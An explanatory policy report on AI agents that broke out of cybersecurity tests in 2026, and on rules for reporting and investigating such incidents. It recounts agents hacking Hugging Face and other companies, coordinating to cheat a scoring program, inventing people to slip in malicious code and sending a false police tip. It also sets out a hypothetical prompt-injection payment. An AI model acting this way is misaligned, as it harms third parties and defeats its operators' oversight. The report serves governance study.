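# Proposals to Record AI Incidents and Restrain Autonomous AI by Law, and Their Precedents

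## What does it mean to monitor and restrain an autonomous AI system?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment system, to take a series of actions towards a goal with little human supervision. Companies use agents to write software, fill in forms, serve customers and search scientific databases. During 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems, or acted on live websites, without being asked to. Company leaders, researchers and governments responded by calling for a shared record of such events, a body to investigate them, and laws that limit or stop the agents.

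Monitoring an agent means following what it does and comparing that with what its operator (the person or organisation running it) wanted. Restraining it means deciding in advance what it can reach and what it may do there, and keeping a way to stop it. Both jobs fall first to the operator, but operators already leave much of the work to machines. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony to Congress by Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Painter said that the companies training the most capable models now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch and restrain those models in testing, because there is too much data for researchers to sift.

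### Agents and chatbots

A language model on its own produces text. A layer of ordinary software around it, which engineers call scaffolding, makes it an agent. The scaffolding gives the model a list of tools with descriptions. The model writes a request to use one of them, such as to open a page, run a command or send a payment. The software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request. The loop runs until the model writes that the task is done or the software stops it. Some systems contain several agents and additional software to coordinate them.

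If a chatbot misunderstands a shop's refund policy, it gives a customer a wrong answer, which someone has a chance to question or check before any money moves. If an agent with access to the shop's refund system makes the same mistake, it pays out a refund that the policy doesn't allow. Nobody reviews the mistake before it takes effect, and the agent's next step may already build on it.

Chatbots can still do harm. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists failures that can lead to an incident, including inventing facts and flattering users in ways that feed delusions or encourage self-harm. In those cases, though, the harm passes through a person who acts on the words. An agent can act directly, so it makes sense to ask what it is permitted to do, much as an employer asks what an employee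 may charge to the company card.

### "Super intelligence" in US federal documents

The most precise definitions now available come from the US government, which uses the term "SI agent" (short for "Super Intelligence agent") where almost everyone else would write "AI agent". The usage dates from *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September.

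*Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes an order directing federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The new term covers the same technologies as the old one, because the order uses the definition of AI already in federal law. That definition includes any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment.

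Outside the government, "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. She also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress in the first week of December to ban superintelligence, presumably in this sense. Federal officials use "SI" for whatever others call AI. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* that a reporter asked the Secretary of Homeland Security in November whether a nationwide halt to flights might be AI-related. Before answering, he corrected the reporter: "We call it 'SI' around here".

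The terminology may change again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, notes that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition of the new term. Giella found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". A search for only one term will miss incident reports that use the other, which makes a national record harder to compile. The new term does not mean that a system is more advanced, so an "SI incident" in a federal document may involve nothing more capable than the agents already on sale.

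### Incidents, near misses and control incidents

In the general sense, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. Neither definition is precise enough for a company to know what to record, and computer security was the first field to need more precise ones.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's general guide to incident response, defines an "event" as anything observable that involves computing equipment, such as a login. An adverse event is one with a bad consequence, whatever the cause, so a power failure qualifies. A cybersecurity incident is narrower, and the guide takes its definition from a 2014 federal statute. An occurrence is an incident if, without lawful authority,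 it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system. Confidentiality concerns who can see the information or system, integrity whether it is still as it should be, and availability whether the people entitled to use it can do so. An occurrence is also an incident if it breaks, or is about to break, the law, a security policy or procedure, or an acceptable-use policy. The definition does not require an attacker, though all seven of the guide's examples involve one.

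This scheme is a poor fit for an agent that oversteps on its own. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave such events their own category in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a voluntary guide for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The guide defines a control incident, which it calls an "SI control incident", as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have put these in place either to define the task or to make sure that people could oversee it.

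The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from the older category of cybersecurity incident, in which a system or the information on it is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without instruction. An event can also be a control incident alone, and the agencies mention agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make financial transactions without authorisation.

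Three words in the new definition largely determine what counts as a control incident. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any hostile party directed the action, so a criminal who sets an agent to commit fraud has not produced a control incident, however large the theft. "Implicit" extends the definition to acts that nobody thought to forbid. This is sensible because no operator can list everything an agent should not do, but it leaves people to argue afterwards about what the operator had tacitly ruled out, and the operator will usually hold the evidence. The agencies give no measure for "significant" and leave severity scores to future work. An incident can qualify even if no outsider is harmed or notices it, as when an agent switches off its own monitoring inside a company's laboratory.

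That last point is a change from NIST's thinking five months earlier. In May, Raunak and Cihon proposed separating attacks on AI systems, with the AI as "object", from incidents that AI induces through misuse or malfunction, with the AI as "subject". Their working definition of the AI-induced kind required harm. The October definition is broader in that it doesn't require harm, but narrower in that it leaves out misuse. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, still uses "SI incidents" in a wider sense that covers attacks, misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so readers have to check which sense each document uses.

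The October guide defines a near miss separately, as an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The older definition of a cybersecurity incident covers anything that "imminently" jeopardises a system, so some close calls already count as full incidents.

### One payment, three versions

In a hypothetical case, a shop has built a new checkout page and tells its AI agent to test the payment form with a dummy card number.

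In one version, the form rejects the dummy card. The agent searches the shop's shared files, finds the number of a working company card, enters it and makes a real $400 purchase. Nobody told it to, and any reasonable operator would say that a test was not supposed to spend money. This is a control incident if $400 is "significant". It may also be a cybersecurity incident if the shop has a policy on who can use that card, which shows how much the older definition can be stretched. Something similar happened in 2026, when a practice form failed to load and a model under test at the AI company Anthropic submitted visa applications on a live government site instead.

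Now suppose that the dummy card works, but that an attacker has planted a line of text on the checkout page, in white letters on a white background. It tells any AI system reading the page to send $400 to a certain account. The agent treats the line as part of its instructions and pays. Security researchers call this trick prompt injection. For NIST, NSA and CISA such a payment is an instructed action, since an adversary directed it, and they do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. It is a cybersecurity incident of a fairly ordinary sort, with an attacker on one side and the shop's system as the target, even though the agent was the thing that paid. (The word "primary" leaves some room. If the agent, once hijacked, went on to do things the attacker had not asked for, those further acts might count as uninstructed.)

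In the remaining version there is no attacker. The agent finds the company card and fills in the form, but the payment system holds the transaction until an employee approves it, and the employee refuses. Two careful people could disagree about whether to record this as a near miss or a control incident. It looks like a near miss because no money moved. But if the file with the card number was off limits to the agent, it had already broken a control before it reached the payment page, which would make this a control incident.

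The shop's bank statement shows the same $400 for the unprompted payment and for the hijacked one. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that an attack on a model and a model that crosses a boundary unaided can produce similar headlines, though they are very different events. Telling the two payments apart requires the agent's logs and a copy of the page as it stood that day. The blocked payment does not appear on the statement, so nobody outside the shop will learn of it unless the shop chooses to report it.

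### Record, body and rule

The calls of 2026 run together three demands which different people make for different reasons.

One proposal is for a shared incident database, which would collect companies' accounts of incidents and near misses so that others can learn from them. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), another set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority about an event that qualifies. Both could supply the database. Another proposal is for an investigating body with the power to obtain logs and question staff, which would work out what happened and why. The last is for rules that limit or stop agents. These range from restrictions on what an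 agent may access, through an emergency brake (a required means of stopping a system quickly), to pre-release approval, under which a public body must test and accept a model before it goes on the market.

Many people support one of these and oppose another, but each works poorly alone. The $400 payment could be recorded as a control incident or an attack, depending on its cause, which at first only the shop and its suppliers can investigate. If nobody else checks, the database contains only companies' accounts of their own conduct. An investigating body can check those accounts, but it cannot investigate incidents it never hears about. If it works through one event at a time, it also needs the record to see that a dozen other shops have had the same close call.

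Rules for AI agents depend on both a record of incidents and investigations into them. A legislator who wants to keep agents away from live payment systems has to know whether unprompted payments are common, and whether human approval stops them, before deciding if approval is enough. If hijacking turns out to be the more common cause, restricting what the agent reads would help more than restricting what it can spend. Hoefer lists others who would use a common record: evaluators would learn which behaviours to test for, standards bodies which precautions work, insurers which controls reduce risk, and courts which failures a company should have foreseen. Records and investigations also depend on rules, because unless companies are required to report, the record holds only what they volunteer, and an investigator without legal powers sees only what they choose to show.

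*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes combining all of this in a single procedure. Before releasing a frontier system, a company would have to write a "national security case" setting out claims about the system's safety. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident, and the company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could coordinate an emergency containment and would have the authority to obtain the information it needs to find the cause.

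The definition ties what a company must report to what it promised. If the maker of the shop's agent had claimed that the agent never uses a card it was not given, the blocked payment would count as an incident, and nobody would need to argue over whether a control had failed. But the scheme leaves out any danger about which nobody made a claim. The October guide's word "implicit" would include such dangers, but would lead to more argument about what the word covers.

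The three demands can also conflict. A useful report covers what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want those same facts. Harsher rules therefore give a company more reason to write a thin report or to decide that an event was not "significant". This explains the interest in a safe harbour, a rule that protects those who report promptly and candidly from some penalties. It would give up some of the punishment in exchange for fuller reports, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much companies would otherwise hide.

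## Which incidents prompted the calls of 2026, and how did they come to light?

Most of the incidents behind the calls of 2026 happened while companies were testing how well their models could hack. Developers run such tests before a release to find out how much damage a model could do. They switch off some of the safeguards in customers' versions, because those would hide what the model can do. A common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The practice machine normally sits in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have no open route to the internet.

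### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent was involved. Five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

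OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which an agent must exploit a software weakness to obtain a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some may have no solution. OpenAI intended the agents to work offline and in isolation from one another. Agents that were stuck began leaving notes for others in an internal service for installing software, and then reached the internet through that service. An internal research model, which OpenAI did not plan to release, drove most of the activity. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

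According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents also copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Along the way, they took over an application that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud provider, and after the attack they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this touched its customers' data.

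The agents gained nothing by going into Hugging Face. METR found that the agents had a general method for producing the flags within hours of setting up their message board. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag, and they went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about that program. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how flags were obtained.

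OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. The first note dates from 12 May, and a team inside the company saw both the message board and forbidden internet access later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the software service offline. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in. In its report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Each of these episodes was at least a near miss for the outside world, and a record that the right people had read might have kept the tests switched off.

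### What METR could and could not examine

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. They worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, the second time to supply a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.

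The investigators had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. It also limited the period under investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. The terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its plans for repair. The investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers, and they had no direct access to the company's infrastructure.

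OpenAI could strike any non-public information from the published text, and it limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets. METR states that these restrictions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in its report. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR needed that access because nobody could read so many transcripts, some of them millions of words long, in six days. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, did much of the reading. METR reports that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and says it cannot rule out that they lied. It also admits that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its findings.

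As a result, the available account covers the agents in detail but includes very little about OpenAI. The warnings that the company missed in May and June are public because it chose to describe them, and no outsider has checked its description.

### Anthropic's search and Meta's disclosure

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which began on 23 July and found three incidents within a day. In each, Claude was attempting a capture-the-flag challenge built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

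In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security firm, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the firm's infrastructure. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

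In a September follow-up to its July review, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. The incident came to light when Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate, and found a batch that the July review had overlooked. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The follow-up also describes worse damage from the Opus 4.7 case than the July report had, including that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

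Meta disclosed its own case on 5 August, and much less is known about it. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 was also taking a capture-the-flag test run with Irregular, and a set-up error again gave the model access to the internet. It breached the systems of another company, which Meta has not named. A person quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model also made changes to those systems. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) requested a timeline of when Meta detected the intrusion and when it told the victim, with a deadline of 7 September. On 17 September, the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* still described Meta as investigating.

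Another case came to light on 4 August, when the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that in this case the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade a human reviewer to accept it, according to extracts from the institute's report in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026).

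### The Medicare portal and the Gemini tests

In June, an OpenAI agent entered parts of the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal that were not open to the public. It was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia, not carrying out a hacking exercise. The portal publishes health statistics for anyone to download, so the agent had a legitimate reason to be on the site. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) sets out what is agreed. OpenAI says the agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and neither side has found evidence that it reached anyone's medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who called the incident a hack, also says the agent wrote files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining that claim in late September, and OpenAI's published account does not confirm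 it.

The breach did little harm, and much of the anger in Canberra was about how OpenAI disclosed it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. The company has since apologised, saying it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own inquiry. The Australian government may have been responsible for some of the delay, since *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) cites emails and texts that reveal delays and worries within the government.

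Google's case became public in the same month, but the events took place in May. Irregular was testing Gemini against a fictional company whose name, by human error, overlapped with a real internet address. Some of the test machines also had internet access by accident. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini got into one organisation's system by guessing passwords, and into two others with login details left exposed online. Google says that the model stopped once it had determined that the systems were real, that all three companies know about the intrusions, and that they suffered no damage.

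Fischer and Presta say that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The tests took place four months before Google's disclosure, so Fischer and Presta are presumably counting from when Google found out. By the time Google spoke, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had made disclosures, two of them about tests by the same firm.

### Government forms, a police tip and Epoch AI's website

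Anthropic's October report concerned ordinary web tasks. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice visa form submitted 20 incomplete applications to the live State Department site in May and August. Hoefer notes that the department processed none of them and says its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself informed the government.

The same report disclosed that in July a model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic did not detect this until late September and told the police in early October. The police objected to the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it. A false tip could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and the recipient cannot tell that it came from a model being tested.

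In the last of the main cases, the testers wanted to see misbehaviour. In October, Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. According to Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, the agents searched the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for answers that did not exist. They probed the site for weaknesses, tried to break into its database and posed as named members of Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they twice got back to the real one. Nobody was harmed.

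Trajectory and Epoch each published a report, though no regulator had asked them to. In its report, Trajectory admitted to a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Neely thinks the two were so candid because each knew the other would publish. That pressure was missing in several other cases, where the affected organisation either had not noticed the agent or could not tell who was running it.

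### When each case happened, and when people learned of it

All dates in the table are in 2026. "Detection" means detection by the organisation that ran the agent or supplied the model, and a dash means the accounts above give no date.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
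| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth incident (Anthropic) | January | August or September | Before publication | September |
| Unnamed company (Meta) | – | – | – | 5 August |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | About a month before notice | 84 days after the access | 24 September |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Probably July | – | 18 September |
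| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | – | – | 9 October |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |
| Epoch AI's website (Trajectory Labs) | October | – | – | 13 November |

Anthropic began contacting the three affected organisations three days after it identified the incidents, but by then the earliest was about three months old. The police tip took roughly two months to detect and perhaps a week or two to report. In these cases nearly all the delay came before anyone at the company knew, so a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have changed little. It would have mattered more for the Medicare portal incident, which OpenAI knew about for a month without telling the Australian government.

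The detection dates are also less definite than they appear. OpenAI counts from an alert on 19 July, but its staff had linked strange activity to the ExploitGym tests on 27 June, without recognising that it could harm outsiders.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Headlines often described these agents as having "gone rogue". Techdirt calls this an unhelpful anthropomorphism, good for clickbait, that obscures more important issues. Much evidence supports this criticism. People chose to run the models without their usual safeguards, left internet connections open, and set problems that had no solution. Irregular says there was no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" in its own tests. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio told Cyber Daily that Meta's model "didn't need to be clever" to get into another company. In an interview for *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic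 and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, faulted the developers for not watching their models in real time.

Others answer that bad containment does not explain what the agents did once they were out. OpenAI itself refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". Hoefer says much the same of the visa applications. In the Hugging Face incident, each agent had instructions to use one specified weakness in one practice target. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then reasoned that the goal still required a solution. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own inquiry, was more charitable and told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

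The best evidence on the dispute is Anthropic's retraction of its first explanation. In July the company called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had been told that everything was simulated and appeared to believe it. Its researchers then replayed the Mythos 5 transcript from various points and changed what the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model mention possible harm more often but had little effect on what it did, and it stopped only when shown unambiguous proof. Anthropic now says that it should not have relied on the model's own statements about what it believed, and attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Google's statement that Gemini's conduct was not misalignment deserves some caution, because it rests on a similar argument about mistaken targets and Google has published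 no comparable experiment.

Anthropic also maintains that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. Even then, the models would still have been willing to cause the harm. The word "rogue" is misleading in one respect, because it suggests an agent with its own aims, and Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned exercise. That objection is harder to apply to the Hugging Face agents. METR found that some of them took part in experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents cheat.

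## What must a company report today when its AI agent goes wrong?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no law clearly required OpenAI to report it. The company told the public and the European Commission, though lawyers still disagree about whether it had to notify the Commission. Fischer and Presta find that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents. California and the European Union have reporting laws in force, and laws in New York and Illinois will take effect at the start of 2027.

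| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | State authorities |
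| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days at most; 10 for a death, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities |

Nearly all of these duties fall on the company that makes the model or system. The shop whose agent made an unprompted $400 purchase would not have to report it under any of them. Article 73 comes closest to applying, because a business that uses a high-risk system must also give notice of a serious incident. But the EU's high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and border control, not testing a checkout page.

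### California's threshold

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It makes no exception for unreleased models, so it would cover the internal research model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack if that model's training passed the threshold. Every developer the law covers must report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be penalized. The attorney general can sue them for up to $1 million per violation, which is a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size.

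Whether the breach was reportable depends on the definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four branches. One covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and another covers loss of control of a model. Both require that the event cause death or injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they hurt nobody, so the loss-of-control branch does not cover the breach.

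The next branch is harm from a "catastrophic risk". The conduct in the Hugging Face breach fits this branch rather well, since the statute mentions both a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. But a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident, and the breach was nowhere near that size.

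The remaining branch does not require a victim. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion probably would not have helped OpenAI. However, it is doubtful that the agents deceived OpenAI in the required sense, because a team there had already seen the agents' notes to one another in May.

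California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. That is hard to dispute under the branches that require injury or enormous damage. It is more arguable under the deception branch, and a similar case with better-hidden messages might meet the threshold.

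Even a mandatory report would not have informed the public directly, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. SB 53 instead provides for an anonymised yearly summary from 2027.

### New York and Illinois from January

The two new state laws shorten the deadline to 72 hours. New York's penalties are higher, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws have essentially the same reporting trigger as California's, so Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-out so far has clearly met it in any of the three states.

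The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face breach might well have qualified. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this wording and brought the act close to California's.

The shorter deadline would not have changed the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI made its public statement two days after the alert of 19 July. OpenAI waited a month in the Medicare portal case, but that breach did too little harm to count as a critical safety incident, so no deadline applied.

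Illinois goes further than California in some ways. In the Huxiu legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Zhang Ying notes that SB 315 lists model development among the activities it regulates, and that the state approach includes yearly outside audits and assessments of the risks of internal use. But the main disclosure duties still apply to deployment. An auditor might find an unreported break-out months later, when the developer's staff had missed it or thought it too minor to mention.

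### The EU's two reporting rules

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, carries this risk. Article 73 applies to systems for high-risk uses, whatever model they run on. Both articles use the same definition of a serious incident, which is one where an AI system directly or indirectly led to a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

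Article 73 clearly does not apply in the Hugging Face case, because a hacking test inside a laboratory is not one of the high-risk uses. It will also have no practical effect until the rules that decide which systems are high-risk apply. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

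Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and opinions differ on whether it covered the breach. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. Stolen credentials and code might amount to serious harm to property, but the act does not say how serious the harm has to be. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes the attack. They add that the Commission's nonbinding guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

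A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, adds some detail. Signatories have five days from becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack, to send the AI Office a first report. If the incident counts as such a breach, OpenAI, which says it discovered it on 19 July, had until 24 July. Signing the code is a way to demonstrate compliance with the act, so a company that ignored the deadline would have to explain why. However, the code cannot widen the statutory definition.

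Unlike Fischer and Presta, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable, although future breaches may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, leaves open whether it was.

Huxiu raises the separate problem that an internal model OpenAI never planned to release might fall outside Article 55, however much harm it did. The act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission's guidelines count a model's life cycle from the start of its main training run, which would bring in testing before release, but that helps less with a model that nobody intends to sell. Some of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the research model, and the exemption would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol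 if it was already on the market.

An unreleased model that breaks into a company may fall outside the California law because the damage is too small, and outside the EU law because the model is not for sale. These gaps need separate fixes, because lowering California's harm threshold would not change the EU's exemption for research models.

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but not about a separate one, known as the RubyGems incident after a public software library. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that the AI Office knew of the second incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv presents this as a failure to comply, though it concedes that the act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Because the threshold is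 vague, the company makes the initial judgment about whether an incident meets it.

### The AI Office's investigation

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or for giving it incomplete or misleading answers. Because the attack came before 2 August, a fine for how OpenAI answers the AI Office now would probably be easier to justify legally than one for what happened in July.

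Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed on 29 August that the office had sent requests for information to developers of advanced models. Huxiu puts the number of developers at more than 30, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office was investigating OpenAI over Hugging Face, and Anthropic over its model's access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article, the office wrote to the two companies because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

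"Investigation" may be too strong a word for this, since a request for information is an early step and does not mean that the office has found a violation. The case had not visibly progressed by 30 November, when Fischer and Presta still described it as unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack.

California's emergency office had no reporting duty it could rely on to get more than OpenAI chose to publish. The EU office is at least asking for more. But GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident, or require developers to share the lessons with one another. If the EU office is satisfied with the answers, other companies may learn nothing from them.

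### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in early October, after a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). In its first action, a response to Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications, the Force told companies they must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

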